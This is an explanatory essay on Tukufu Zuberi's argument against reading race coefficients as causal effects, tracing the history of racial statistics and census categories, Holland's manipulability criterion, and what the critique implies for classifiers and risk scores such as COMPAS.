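# Deracialising social statistics: Tukufu Zuberi's critique of race as a variable, and what it means for classifiers and risk scores

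## Zuberi's argument and the statistics it concerns

Tukufu Zuberi is an American sociologist and demographer who argues that social scientists routinely misread racial data by treating race as a personal trait that partly causes outcomes such as lower pay or an earlier death. He reads the same data as evidence of racial stratification, meaning the ranking of a population into racial groups with unequal rights, resources and privileges. He uses the word "deracialise" for analysing racial data without treating race as a natural trait or a cause. Zuberi wrote about social science, but later researchers have applied his critique to computer programs that sort people or estimate their risks. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019), for example, opens with a passage from Zuberi.

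Tukufu Zuberi was born Antonio McDaniel and raised in the housing projects of Oakland, California. He later took a Swahili name meaning "beyond praise" and "strength", according to the Annenberg School for Communication's profile, *Tukufu Zuberi, Ph.D.* He received his doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1989 and has taught at the University of Pennsylvania since the late 1980s. Much of his work consists of counting populations, so he criticises racial statistics as someone who produces population statistics himself. His first book, published in 1995, was about mortality in the nineteenth-century colonisation of Liberia. He also led the African Census Analysis Project, which joined Penn researchers with African institutions to make census data more useful, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Lasry Family Professor of Race Relations*.

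Zuberi makes the argument in three main works. The journal article *Deracializing Social Statistics* (2000) appeared in an issue of the *Annals of the American Academy of Political and Social Science* that Zuberi co-edited in honour of the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. The book *Thicker Than Blood: How Racial Statistics Lie* (2001) covers the history of racial classification and of social statistics, then turns to how researchers should handle racial data now. *Redirect that data* (2001), a short version for newspaper readers, came out a month before the book.

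The third work is *White Logic, White Methods* (2008), a collection that Zuberi edited with the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva. It won a book award from the American Sociological Association and includes a chapter by Zuberi with the same title as the 2000 article. The collection's charge is broader and angrier. Arellano, in *Questioning the Science*, quotes its definition of "white methods" as "practical tools used to manufacture empirical data and analysis" in support of racial stratification. A reader can accept the narrower point about how to read a race variable (the column in a dataset that assigns each person to a racial category) without accepting that description of the methods as a whole.

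### What a regression does

Zuberi's narrower point concerns a number that researchers obtain from regression, a procedure for finding the equation that best fits a set of data. Logan (2022), in *Race and ethnicity in empirical analysis*, an introduction for economists and policymakers, writes the equation in its general form:

y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e

Here y is the outcome, such as an hourly wage, and each x is a variable that might go with it, such as schooling. The term a is a starting value, and e is the part of each person's outcome that the equation misses. Each b is a coefficient, the difference in the outcome associated with a one-unit difference in its x when the other variables stay fixed.

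Take eight invented workers.

| Worker | Race variable | Years of education after high school | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 0 | $19 |
| 2 | White | 0 | $21 |
| 3 | White | 4 | $27 |
| 4 | White | 4 | $29 |
| 5 | Black | 0 | $16 |
| 6 | Black | 0 | $17 |
| 7 | Black | 0 | $18 |
| 8 | Black | 4 | $25 |

The white workers average $24 an hour and the Black workers $19, a gap of $5. To run the regression, an analyst codes the race variable as 1 for Black and 0 for white, and a computer then finds the values that make the squared errors add up to as little as possible. For these eight people the result is:

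wage = 20 − 3 × (Black) + 2 × (years of education)

Each extra year of education is associated with $2 more an hour. The white workers average one more year of education than the Black workers, so this difference accounts arithmetically for $2 of the $5 gap. The other $3 is the coefficient on race, which means that Black workers in this table earn $3 an hour less than white workers with the same education.

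The equation does not identify the cause of the gap. Employers may pay Black workers less for the same job, or hire them into worse jobs. Black workers may also have gone to poorer schools, a difference that years of schooling do not measure. As Logan recounts, economists have changed how they interpret the race coefficient. Traditional theory predicted that it would fall to about zero once the analyst had included everything relevant to productivity, and economists commonly took whatever remained as evidence of discrimination. Most have since dropped that interpretation, because a wage regression leaves out things that are hard to measure, such as persistence or communication skills. Logan replies that an omitted factor can produce a racial gap only if it differs by race itself, and that this difference must then be explained. If the missing factor is school quality, the unequal schools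 are part of the racial inequality under study.

Three terms help sort out such cases. A *confounder* influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If rich parents buy their children more education and also find them better jobs, family wealth confounds the relation between education and wages. A *mediator* lies on the path between the supposed cause and the outcome. If segregation leaves Black children with less education, and this later lowers their pay, education is a mediator between racial classification and wages. A *proxy* stands in for something not measured directly, as the race variable does for school quality when the data don't include school quality.

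### The argument in outline

Zuberi's case runs from the making of racial categories to the policies that people build on racial statistics.

1. **Racial categories were a means of justifying a ranking.** Europeans were arguing for democracy while they enslaved Africans and colonised other peoples. That contradiction needed a defence, Zuberi writes, and racial statistics lent it scientific credibility, with several founders of modern statistics taking part as eugenicists.

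2. **Statisticians record the categories as fixed traits.** Researchers usually define race as something an individual has from birth, like a blood type. Zuberi contrasts the United States, where a person's race cannot change, with Brazil, where it can. In Brazil race is plainly "a dynamic characteristic dependent on other social circumstances". American data hide that dependence because each person's entry stays the same.

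3. **Analysts read the coefficient as an effect of race.** Having put race into the equation beside education, they interpret its coefficient in the same way, as what race does to wages. Zuberi denies that race can be a cause at all, partly because nobody can change a person's race and watch what follows. The habit he describes has lasted: *Examining racism in health services research*, a critique from within that discipline, complains that researchers "insert race variables into models" without asking what those variables measure.

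4. **The causal reading presents the results of social treatment as properties of people.** In the invented table, $3 an hour becomes something that being Black does to a worker. The people who set the wages and ran the schools have dropped out of the sentence. For Zuberi the extreme case is *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that sought to explain social differences in crime, wealth and test scores by presumed intellectual ability.

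5. **Policy then acts on the wrong object.** If the trouble lies in the people, the remedy is to change them or to give up on them. Zuberi holds that research of the *Bell Curve* kind helped create the climate in which the United States cut support for poor families raising children. Logan gives a milder example. Policymakers concentrated on education as the way to close racial gaps in wages and wealth, yet large gaps in wealth remain between Black and white Americans who are both highly educated.

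Zuberi's argument is weakest where it moves from a causal reading of race to a belief about what people are like. Calling a coefficient "the effect of race" does not by itself commit anyone to a theory of racial traits. An economist who uses the phrase may mean only the effect of how employers treat Black applicants. Logan writes that a wage model could show that "being Black reduces wages", the phrasing Zuberi objects to, but the same report urges readers to see the coefficient as a sign of a process happening to a group.

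Zuberi anticipates part of this. He also criticises "well-intentioned scholars", including those who use racial statistics to refute racists, because he thinks their methods perpetuate the mistake whatever their intentions. That claim depends on how readers interpret such findings, so it needs evidence about readers. The newspaper essay gives examples of bad research but doesn't measure its influence, so it supports its account of the misreading better than its claim that the misreading leads to bad policy.

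### What Zuberi does not claim

In the abstract of the 2000 article, Zuberi locates the major error in how racial statistics are interpreted, although the title *How Racial Statistics Lie* may suggest that the figures are false. He writes that social statisticians "may have measured racial classification correctly", because an American's race does not change. In the invented table, the Black workers do earn $5 less on average and the regression's arithmetic is correct, but Zuberi disputes the interpretation that an analyst writes underneath.

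He also does not ask governments to stop collecting racial data. In the newspaper essay, he says that phasing the data out would be better scientifically, but that in a society still divided by race this would only let people ignore discrimination and would put "the cart before the horse". Hanna and colleagues quote a passage in which he writes, "Before the data can be deracialized, we must deracialize the social circumstances" behind racial stratification. In the meantime, researchers can change how they interpret the figures. He approves of some existing work on these grounds, including William Bowen and Derek Bok's study of affirmative action, which examined how a social policy affected racial stratification.

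Zuberi writes that "Race cannot be a cause because race does not exist." Taken literally, this would leave nothing for racial data to record, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. But he goes on to say that race is an idea and not a physical reality, and that it has served to perpetuate injustice. This is a form of constructivism about race, the view that social practices, not biology, create and maintain racial categories. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, traces the American categories to slavery and colonisation, and later to immigration law and segregation, and insists that a category with such a history is still real in its effects. On that view, a race variable can accurately record where a society has placed someone without describing that person's nature.

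### Explaining an outcome and predicting it

Zuberi was writing about research that tries to explain why one group earns less or dies younger than another. Many of the programs to which later researchers apply his critique classify cases or predict outcomes instead. A *classifier* uses data to assign cases to categories, such as loan applications to "approve" or "refuse". A *risk score* is a number estimating how likely a person is to have some future outcome. The best-known example in this debate is COMPAS, a commercial product that estimates whether a criminal defendant will offend again. A risk score becomes a classifier when somebody sets a cut-off and treats everyone above it as high risk.

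The same equation can serve either purpose. Suppose a lender wants to guess the wage of a ninth worker, who is Black and has four years of education after high school. The equation gives 20 − 3 + 8, or $25. This guess will be about as good whether the $3 deduction comes from biased employers or from bad schools, provided the new worker comes from the same labour market as the other eight. Someone building a predictive model can therefore include any variable that improves the guesses, without deciding whether it is a confounder, a mediator or a proxy.

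A government that wants to close the gap needs to know what causes it. If employers pay Black workers less for the same work, enforcing equal pay should shrink the $3 gap. If the cause is school quality, enforcement may do little, and improving schools may do a lot. A model can be excellent for prediction and useless for explanation, or the reverse, because explanation requires working out what would happen if something changed, whereas prediction assumes that the conditions behind the old data will continue.

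This limits how far Zuberi's argument reaches. He mainly objects that analysts mistake a coefficient for an effect of race, but the maker of a risk score may not claim anything about effects. A company could accept everything he says about causes and still sell the score, because accepting it would not make the score's predictions less accurate.

Other parts of the critique do carry over. A predictive model learns from records, and the people who made those records had to decide who belonged in which category. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue that race is a "social fact" about a person's political and social position, not an inherent property. Racial statistics therefore give no stable "ground truth", the supposedly correct answers that engineers use to train and check a program. People who use the score can also mistake treatment for a trait. A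 judge who sees "high risk" beside a name may take it as a fact about the defendant's character, although the estimate may partly reflect how heavily the police patrol the defendant's neighbourhood. The score can then affect the defendant's life, for example if the judge relies on it to keep the defendant in jail and the defendant loses a job as a result.

Researchers and journalists also use race to make comparisons. When the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues examined COMPAS, they compared how often Black and white defendants received high scores. Hanna and colleagues call the dispute over COMPAS a cornerstone of research on algorithmic fairness. Such a comparison needs a race variable, but it doesn't have to treat race as a cause or use it to predict what anyone will do. It is close to the use of racial data that Zuberi defends, because the subject is how an institution treats people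 whom it or others have classified by race.

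## How race became a variable and what it records

Comparing how Black and white defendants fare requires first deciding which defendants are Black. Zuberi devotes two of the three parts of *Thicker Than Blood* to the history of such decisions. He starts with slavery. Before 1453, most slaves around the Mediterranean were of European origin. Slavery became racial only in the sixteenth century, when European traders began shipping Africans to plantations in the Americas. Racial ranking outlived slavery, and by the late nineteenth century its defenders could draw on censuses and a new science of statistics.

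### The eugenicists who built statistics

The English scientists Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher did much to make statistics a mathematical discipline. All three were eugenicists, meaning that they wanted to improve the human population by influencing who had children. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed regression and correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together, largely while studying how parents pass traits to their children. Pearson gave correlation its standard formula, and Fisher made the case for randomised experiments. Introductory statistics courses still consist largely of their methods.

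Galton ranked races as part of his interest in heredity. Hanna and colleagues, who take this part of their history from Zuberi, quote his *Hereditary Genius* on "natural ability". Galton thought that modern Europeans had much more of it than "men of the lower races", and hoped that breeding could produce people as far above Europeans as Europeans were above Africans. Legislators acted on such ideas, and by 1926, 23 of the 48 American states had laws permitting sterilisation.

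According to Zuberi, eugenicists first arranged physical variation on a rising scale, then turned that abstract scale into a working system for classifying people by race. With that system, a clerk could enter a race for each person, and an analyst could treat the entry like a measurement of height.

### Two explanations of the same deaths

The early statistical argument about race in the United States was about death. Francis Amasa Walker, an economist who directed the censuses of 1870 and 1880, took the relative decline of the Black population as a sign of its inferiority. His interpretation rested on what Zuberi calls the hypothesis of Black disappearance. Its supporters held that people of African descent were too weak to survive open competition with Europeans, and that slavery had artificially protected them.

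Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at a life insurance company and later president of the American Statistical Association, made the fullest case. In *Who Shall and Shall Not Have a Place in the World?* (2025), the philosopher Lily Hu retells a dispute that the historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad found in the archives. R. M. Cunningham, a prison doctor, had reported that Black prisoners died at far higher rates than white ones, and took this as evidence that Black people were naturally more infirm. In 1894 M. V. Ball, the doctor at Eastern State Penitentiary in Philadelphia, wrote to a medical journal to argue that differences in environment were to blame. Hoffman replied with more figures and concluded that the differences were "physical and permanent". Ball answered with his own figures and asked for a fairer comparison, writing that "we must compare individuals of the same class".

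In 1896 the American Economic Association published Hoffman's *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. He observed that Black Americans died and went to prison at higher rates than white Americans in the North and the South, in cities and in the countryside, at different ages and in both sexes. He argued that because the gap appeared under such varied conditions, those conditions could not be causing it, so the cause had to be race.

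As Hu points out, this works only if the places had no social condition in common. But Black Americans were poor and faced political hostility and exclusion from public life almost everywhere, and comparing Alabama with Pennsylvania cannot rule out a cause that operates in both. Hoffman had compared people by region, age and sex, but he had no group of Black Americans who lived under the same conditions as white Americans.

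An insurer could predict next year's claims without knowing which of the two men was right. But Hoffman also made a claim about the more distant future. If the differences were permanent, better housing and medical care would not remove them, and neither the company nor the government had reason to expect improvement.

W. E. B. Du Bois worked on the same problem with similar tools. He carried out surveys in Philadelphia and published them as *The Philadelphia Negro* (1899). He studied Black Philadelphians as a social group separately from the surroundings they had to live in, and he looked to those surroundings and the group's history to explain its troubles. Zuberi takes him as a model for this reason. He reads Du Bois as treating race as a symptom of what has happened to people, never as the cause of their condition.

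### Whether the history discredits the methods

Zuberi writes that today's statistical methods developed as part of the eugenics movement and still reflect its racist ideologies. A statistician can object that this commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin instead of its merits. Pearson's formula gives the same result whether an egalitarian or a eugenicist uses it. Some of the methods also didn't come from eugenics. Least squares, the procedure used to fit the wage equation for the eight invented workers, came from astronomers who needed to calculate the orbits of comets and planets. They published it in the first decade of the nineteenth century, before Galton was born. Du Bois later used counts and percentages much like Hoffman's and reached the opposite conclusion.

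Zuberi's best reply is that the inherited fault lies in the interpretation, where he himself places the error. Hoffman compared Black and white Americans on the few conditions for which he had figures and attributed the remaining difference to race. A modern analyst who labels a coefficient "the effect of race" makes a similar inference with better methods, usually without sharing any of Hoffman's beliefs.

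The resemblance does not show that the modern habit descends from the older one. Modern analysts may simply have copied the phrase from the way people write about schooling, which appears beside race in the same table of results. To show descent, a historian would have to trace the habit through textbooks and teachers. Even then, the habit would be wrong for reasons unrelated to its origin. The history shows how much harm this misreading has done, but a critic still has to find it in a particular study before accusing that study of it.

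Hu defends the relevance of the history on other grounds, arguing that data never settle a question without background assumptions. In 1896 most American readers assumed that races differed greatly by nature and that Black and white Americans did not live under systematically different conditions. Anyone who believed both would have found Hoffman's conclusion reasonable and seen Ball's request for more data as stalling. Hu compares this to how climate change deniers look today. She concludes that egalitarian statistics will not persuade people who do not already agree unless the statistics come with a political account of why the world is as it is. Du Bois expressed a similar worry in an 1898 essay, writing that the state of public opinion "renders it almost impossible to get at the facts and real conditions".

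Hu's account explains well why readers believed Hoffman, but its suggestion that both men begged the question is less convincing, because their assumptions were not equally testable. Ball asked for a comparison that would have counted against his explanation if it had shown that Black and white people of the same class died at very different rates, whereas Hoffman's assumption let him skip that comparison. Every science depends on assumptions in the way Hu describes, including those with no eugenicists among their founders, so social statistics did not inherit this dependence from Galton.

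### Fixed in the United States, changeable in Brazil

Eugenicists treated race as fixed from birth to death, and so did American law and custom. According to *Defining Race*, a chapter in the National Academies' 2004 report on measuring discrimination, the "one-drop rule" made any child of a Black and a white parent Black, whatever the child looked like. Under such a rule, nothing that happens later in life, such as growing rich, marrying or moving to another state, changes a person's race.

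Zuberi contrasts this with Brazil. The National Academies explain that Latin American societies have generally not divided people into white and nonwhite, and have judged how white someone is by social class as well as appearance. A lawyer may count as whiter than a labourer with the same complexion, and the labourer may describe his own race differently if he becomes a lawyer.

The contrast matters to an analyst, even leaving aside whether a changeable race could be a cause. Suppose Brazilians recorded as white earn more than those recorded as brown. Employers may be favouring white applicants, but people who earn more may also become more likely to call themselves white. An analyst of Brazilian data has to consider both explanations. American data seem to rule out the second, because under the rule nobody's race changes, so race appears to be fixed before every other variable in the table.

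Race has been part of every US census since 1790, but the categories have changed from one decade to the next. A child listed as "Mulatto" in 1890 would have become "Black" in 1900, when the form had no mixed category, then "Mulatto" again in 1910 and "Negro" in 1930. The 1930 census also listed "Mexican" as a race, but officials dropped the category from later censuses after the Mexican government protested. From 1940 to 1970 the Census Bureau assumed that Hispanic people who wrote in a race of their own had misunderstood the question, and recoded them as white. Irish, Italian, Jewish and Polish immigrants also had to struggle to be recognised as white.

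Zuberi concedes more than he needs to when he allows that American statisticians may have recorded race correctly, because the race recorded on an American's form can change even though their ancestry does not.

### The federal categories since 1977

The categories on most American forms now come from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), an agency in the president's executive office. The National Academies quote OMB's description of the categories as "social-political constructs", which it adopted to monitor and enforce civil rights laws. OMB has never presented them as biological. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) describes the directive's three versions.

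| Year | Categories | How a person gets one |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, White), with Hispanic origin as a separate item | People of mixed background go into the category that best reflects how their community recognises them |
| 1997 | Five races, after OMB split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two; Hispanic origin still separate | Preferably by their own answer, and they may choose more than one race |
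| 2024 | Seven categories in one combined question, with "Hispanic or Latino" and "Middle Eastern or North African" beside the five races | By their own answer, with more detailed categories by default |

The last column changed as much as the middle one. In 1977 OMB classified people of mixed background by how their community saw them, but by 1997 it preferred to let people classify themselves. A researcher who compares "Black" Americans in 1980 with "Black" Americans in 2010 may be comparing answers to different questions.

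Such revisions can change the recorded size of a group by millions. The number of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, or from 2.9 to 10.2 per cent of the population. Births alone could not explain that increase. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of it to changes in how it designed the questions and coded the answers. People of Middle Eastern or North African origin, who counted as white under the 1997 standards, are also hard to count. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, puts their number at 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on how one counts ancestry, race and language.

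When the first results of the 2000 census appeared, Zuberi criticised the categories in an interview for Time's *How the Census Colors Our Perception of Racial Issues*. He said that the "Hispanic" population was a creation of political discourse, and that it made little sense to compare it with Black Americans as though both were races. White Cubans and Puerto Ricans, for example, do not have the same experience. He added that Hispanic people made up almost 95 per cent of those who answered "other" to the question on race. The 2024 revision was partly meant to solve this problem, but it put "Hispanic or Latino" on the same list as the races, which is close to the comparison Zuberi objected to.

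In late 2026 the 2024 standards are officially in force, but agencies have made little progress in adopting them. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed in September 2025 that the standards still applied and gave agencies until 28 September 2029 to comply. A later notice from the Office of Management and Budget (2026) let agencies wait until March 2027 to submit their plans for complying. In May 2026 the Census Bureau announced that its large yearly American Community Survey would use the 1997 standards in 2027 after all. Advocates who had worked on the new question called the decision political, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026), since the Bureau had been testing the question for more than a decade.

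On 10 September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed a rule that would restrict demographic questions on the census form, arguing that the count should be "colorblind" and calling race an immaterial characteristic. Schneider (2026) explains in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* that the rule would remove race and ethnicity from the 2030 form. Opponents will almost certainly challenge it in court. Public comment closed on 2 November, and the campaign Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted 149,928 submissions. The Bureau must tell Congress by 1 April 2027 which topics the census will cover.

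The federal government would still have racial data under this proposal. Contreras notes that the Bureau could ask about race in other surveys and take a person's race from existing government records. The Bureau has not said whether those records would replace people's own answers in 2030. If they did, the race variable would contain what another agency had recorded, perhaps years earlier and under older categories.

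### Five things that a race variable can record

The sociologist Wendy Roth, in *The Multiple Dimensions of Race* (2016), distinguishes several dimensions of race that researchers commonly treat as one. The table applies five of them to a hypothetical woman who moved to New York from the Dominican Republic.

| Dimension | What it means | The invented woman |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | How a person sees herself, in her own words | Dominican |
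| Self-classification | The box she ticks on a form with set answers | Some other race |
| Observed race | What other people take her to be | Black, in the eyes of a police officer |
| Reflected race | What she believes other people take her to be | Latina |
| Phenotype | Her physical appearance | Brown skin, curly dark hair |

None of these entries is a mistake, but a single race column can hold only one of them, and the right choice depends on the research. An employer who throws out applications from people he thinks are Black is reacting to observed race. A study of that employer could miss some of the discrimination if it used the applicants' own answers. Identity may be the better choice for a study of how people vote. Software that guesses race from a name or a photograph adds a sixth entry, which may not match any of the other five.

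The choice can change the size of a racial gap. Suppose that worker 8 in the invented wage table, who earns $25 an hour, calls herself Black but her employer takes her for white. If the analyst records observed race instead of self-classification, the white average becomes $24.20 and the Black average $17, so the gap grows from $5 to $7.20 without any change in anyone's pay. In *So What "Should" We Use?* (2017), the sociologists Junia Howell and Michael Emerson used real data to compare how five measures of race related to markers of social inequality. The people and their circumstances stay the same in such a comparison, so any difference between the results comes from the measure.

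### Does a person's recorded race follow their fortunes?

Observers in Brazil judge race partly by social position. In *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (2012), the sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner found that an American's recorded race also shifts with social status.

In Saperstein and Penner's interpretation, race affects inequality, but inequality also affects who is counted as Black. If they are right, the United States is closer to Brazil than Zuberi's contrast between the two countries implies. Their interpretation would also support his broader view that the race variable records a social judgement, because an observer influenced by someone's poverty is recording more than ancestry.

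Rory Kramer, Robert DeFina and Lance Hannon replied in *Racial Rigidity in the United States* (2016) that measurement error may explain the pattern. An invented example shows how random recording errors can produce a link with poverty. It has 10,000 white people, of whom 10 per cent are poor, and 10,000 Black people, of whom 30 per cent are poor. Interviewers record everyone's race twice and tick the wrong box 2 per cent of the time, at random. The table covers everyone the first interviewer recorded as white.

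| Recorded as white at first | White people | Black people, recorded wrongly | Recorded as Black the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 980 | 60 | 78 of 1,040 (7.5%) |
| Not poor | 8,820 | 140 | 314 of 8,960 (3.5%) |

The poor people in this table are twice as likely to "become" Black, although no interviewer paid attention to poverty. This happens because the poor group contains a larger share of Black people whom the first interviewer recorded wrongly, and the second interviewer usually corrects the mistake. Controlling for the earlier entry doesn't solve the problem, because that entry is sometimes wrong.

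A longer series of interviews can help distinguish the two explanations. After a random recording error, a person's entry should return to its usual value whether or not the person stays poor. If poverty itself influences how interviewers record race, people with a long run of "white" entries should start to receive different ones after they become poor.

The title of Saperstein and Penner's reply, *Still Searching for a True Race?*, points to a disagreement about what the variable's true value is, which no series of interviews will settle. If the variable is meant to record ancestry, an interviewer can get it wrong, but if it is meant to record what observers see, the interviewer's sincere impression is the true value. On either view, an interviewer can tick the wrong box by accident, and the arithmetic of the example applies to those accidents.

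Criminal justice data have the same difficulty, usually without a second entry to check against. The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, supplied the records behind the COMPAS dispute and labelled defendants Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists who analysed the records, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned those labels. Police elsewhere rely on a person's own answer, state records or an officer's impression, and the sociologist Pamela Oliver notes that one person's race can change between records within a single jurisdiction. The journalists could therefore measure a gap between defendants labelled Black and those labelled White, but could not say whose judgement the labels recorded.

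## Why Zuberi says race cannot be a cause

In a dispute with other social scientists, Zuberi denies that race causes anyone's wage, illness or arrest. He would deny it even if every entry in a race variable were correct. He argues that race has no biological reality and so cannot act on anything. He also argues that a person's race cannot change, and that something counts as a cause only if it could have been different for the same person.

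### The argument from biology

In the newspaper essay, Zuberi argues that race cannot cause anything because it does not exist, and he cites the Human Genome Project as proof that race is not biological. This is a good answer to Frederick Hoffman. He blamed high Black death rates on permanent racial traits, and traits that do not exist cannot cause deaths.

An economist who writes "the effect of race" may mean only how employers behave, and the genome has no bearing on that. People can act on a category even if it matches nothing in nature. *Ethno-racial categorisations for biomedical studies*, a critique of racial sorting in medical research, reports a comparison with witchcraft that Lorusso and Bacchini use to defend racial categories. Nobody has ever been a witch, but a historian cannot explain certain executions without mentioning that the neighbours believed the victims were witches.

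In the witchcraft case, the accusation causes the death, and Zuberi can say something similar about race. In *Thicker Than Blood* he says that a person's situation results from racial discrimination in the surrounding society, not from the person's race. The argument from biology therefore rules out inherited racial traits as causes, but Zuberi needs his other argument to rule out racial classification.

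### The argument from manipulability

This argument rests on a rule that the statistician Paul Holland made famous. Zuberi and Bonilla-Silva later included a chapter by Holland in *White Logic, White Methods*. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) starts from a definition of a causal effect that Holland credits to the statistician Donald Rubin.

Suppose that worker 5 in the invented wage table, who earns $16 an hour, could take a training course. The worker then has two potential outcomes. A *potential outcome* is the result a person would have under a given treatment, whether or not they receive it. Let Yᵢ(1) be person i's wage with the course and Yᵢ(0) the same person's wage without it. The effect of the course on that person is

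Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

If worker 5 would earn $19 with the course and $16 without it, the effect is $3. Nobody can observe both wages, because the worker either takes the course or doesn't. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Statisticians usually estimate an average effect for a whole group instead. If a coin toss decides who takes the course, the average wage of the workers who don't take it is roughly what the others would have earned on average without it.

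The coin toss works only because each worker could have been assigned to either group. Holland extends this into a condition on all causes, called *manipulability*. Something counts as a cause only if it could in principle be changed for the same person. An experiment that changes it may be unethical or impractical, but it must be conceivable. In Holland's view, a student's schooling can meet this condition, but their race or gender cannot.

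His rule applies to the race coefficient of −3 in the wage equation as follows.

1. Let 1 stand for Black and 0 for white. The effect of race on worker 5 would be Y₅(1) − Y₅(0).
2. The first term is $16, which is what the worker earns now.
3. The second term would be the wage of the same worker if white. With the training course, the missing wage was a fact that nobody had observed. Here, on Holland's view, there is no such fact, because a unit whose attribute changes is no longer the same unit.
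4. Without a second term there is no individual effect, and so there are no individual effects to average.
5. The regression produces −3 anyway, because it compares Black workers with different people, namely white workers who have the same education. The result is an association between race and pay.

A larger sample would estimate that association more precisely, but it would not turn it into an effect. The argument appeals to Zuberi because, if it is right, the usual interpretation of the coefficient is wrong even when the data are perfect.

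Holland illustrates the rule with three explanations of a woman's good exam result. If she did well because her teacher coached her, the coaching is a cause, since the teacher could have chosen not to coach her. Saying that she did well because she is a woman means only that women did better than men on the exam. Holland finds the third explanation, that she did well because she studied, hard to classify, since she chose to study and nobody could impose studying on her in quite the same sense.

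Researchers can also disagree about whether something is an attribute or a cause. Ronald Fisher argued in the 1950s that smoking might merely indicate a genetic difference between smokers and other people. His critics replied that heavier smokers had more lung cancer and that people who stopped had less. Holland interprets their reply as an attempt to show that smoking is a cause rather than an attribute, because people can smoke more or less.

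### What Holland would measure instead

Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, still finds a use for the race variable. He recommends choosing a real intervention and asking whether its effect differs between racial groups, which statisticians call an interaction. The researcher compares the average of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) among Black people with the average among white people. Now 1 and 0 stand for receiving the intervention or not, so nobody's race has to change.

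Holland's example comes from a study of tests whose makers constructed them to manipulate the distribution of Black and white test takers' scores. The treatment is the choice of test, and any student could have taken a different one. Suppose that a testing company randomly assigns students to two versions and obtains these invented averages:

| Students | Version A | Version B | Effect of using B instead of A |
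|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| Black | 50 | 57 | +7 |

Using version B reduces the gap from 10 points to 4, so the company's choice of questions accounts for 6 points of the gap on version A. An analyst with only the version A scores would have obtained a race coefficient of −10 and might have called it the effect of race.

Zuberi praised Bowen and Bok's study of affirmative action for this kind of research. But readers can misinterpret an interaction too. If a training course raises white workers' pay by $3 an hour and Black workers' pay by $1, one reader may conclude that employers do not reward Black workers for their training, and another that Black workers learn less. Holland's method measures the two effects but does not explain why they differ, so an analyst who believes in racial traits can still use them to explain the difference.

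### Whether the two arguments fit together

Zuberi argues both that race does not exist and that it is a permanent attribute of a person. As a constructivist, he can hold both views without contradiction by applying the first to biological race and the second to racial classification, which American custom keeps constant for each person.

This makes the arguments consistent but weakens the one from manipulability. If a classification comes from a social rule, the same person could have had a different one under a different rule. The 1930 census form listed "Mexican" as a race and the 1940 form did not, so the same people were classified differently. Holland requires only that a change be possible in principle, and officials have made this change in practice.

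The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) illustrates the difficulty with *The Sneetches*, a children's book by Dr. Seuss. Some Sneetches have stars on their bellies and enjoy privileges that the others lack. A machine then arrives that can add or remove stars, so a researcher could observe how others treat the same Sneetch with a star and without one. The nearest human equivalent is a Black person who passes as white, and the Council accepts that race can potentially be interpreted as a cause in such cases.

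The Council adds that deep racial inequality could not survive where people changed race easily, because members of the disadvantaged group would join the other one. The near-impossibility of changing race therefore makes the statistician's work harder and helps keep the hierarchy in place. This supports Zuberi's account of racial stratification. But it also means that race is hard to change because of how a society works, which does not show that a person's race could not have been different.

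Brazil raises the same problem more directly. In the abstract of the 2000 article, Zuberi writes that where an individual's race can change, "race is not an attribute". If so, the argument from manipulability does not apply there. An official who recorded a man as brown could have recorded him as white, so both of the man's potential outcomes make sense. It is hard to tell whether his classification affected his wage or his wage affected his classification, but that is a problem of evidence, and similar problems arise with training courses.

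So this argument cannot show that race is never a cause. At most it applies to countries where a person's race stays the same, and even in the United States some people's recorded race changes. Zuberi could rely instead on the argument from biology, which applies equally in Brazil, but that argument does not rule out classification as a cause. He could also say that the real cause in Brazil is the act of classifying someone. That seems right, but people classify each other in the United States too, so classification could also be a cause there.

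### Marcellesi's defence of race as a cause

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, a philosophical reply to Holland and Rubin, reconstructs their argument as five premises:

1. Race is a necessary property of a person, meaning one that the person could not have lacked.
2. A person of one race therefore could not have been of another.
3. Nothing informative is therefore true about what would have happened if the person had been of another race.
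4. The effect of race on an individual is therefore undefined.
5. Every cause has a defined effect on individuals.

It follows that race is not a cause. Marcellesi rejects premises 1 and 5.

Marcellesi argues against premise 5 using one of Holland's own examples. Holland denies that a pupil's achievement in primary school can cause the choice of a secondary school, because he finds it difficult to imagine achievement as a treatment in an experiment. Yet a pupil's results help determine which schools will offer a place. Marcellesi concludes that some causes fall outside Holland's framework.

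Holland can reasonably reply that he was describing the kind of cause that experiments measure. He admits that he is putting his position contentiously, and he notes that Aristotle distinguished several meanings of "cause". But this reply doesn't help Zuberi much, because it supports only the claim that Holland's framework cannot define an effect of race, which is much weaker than the claim that race cannot be a cause.

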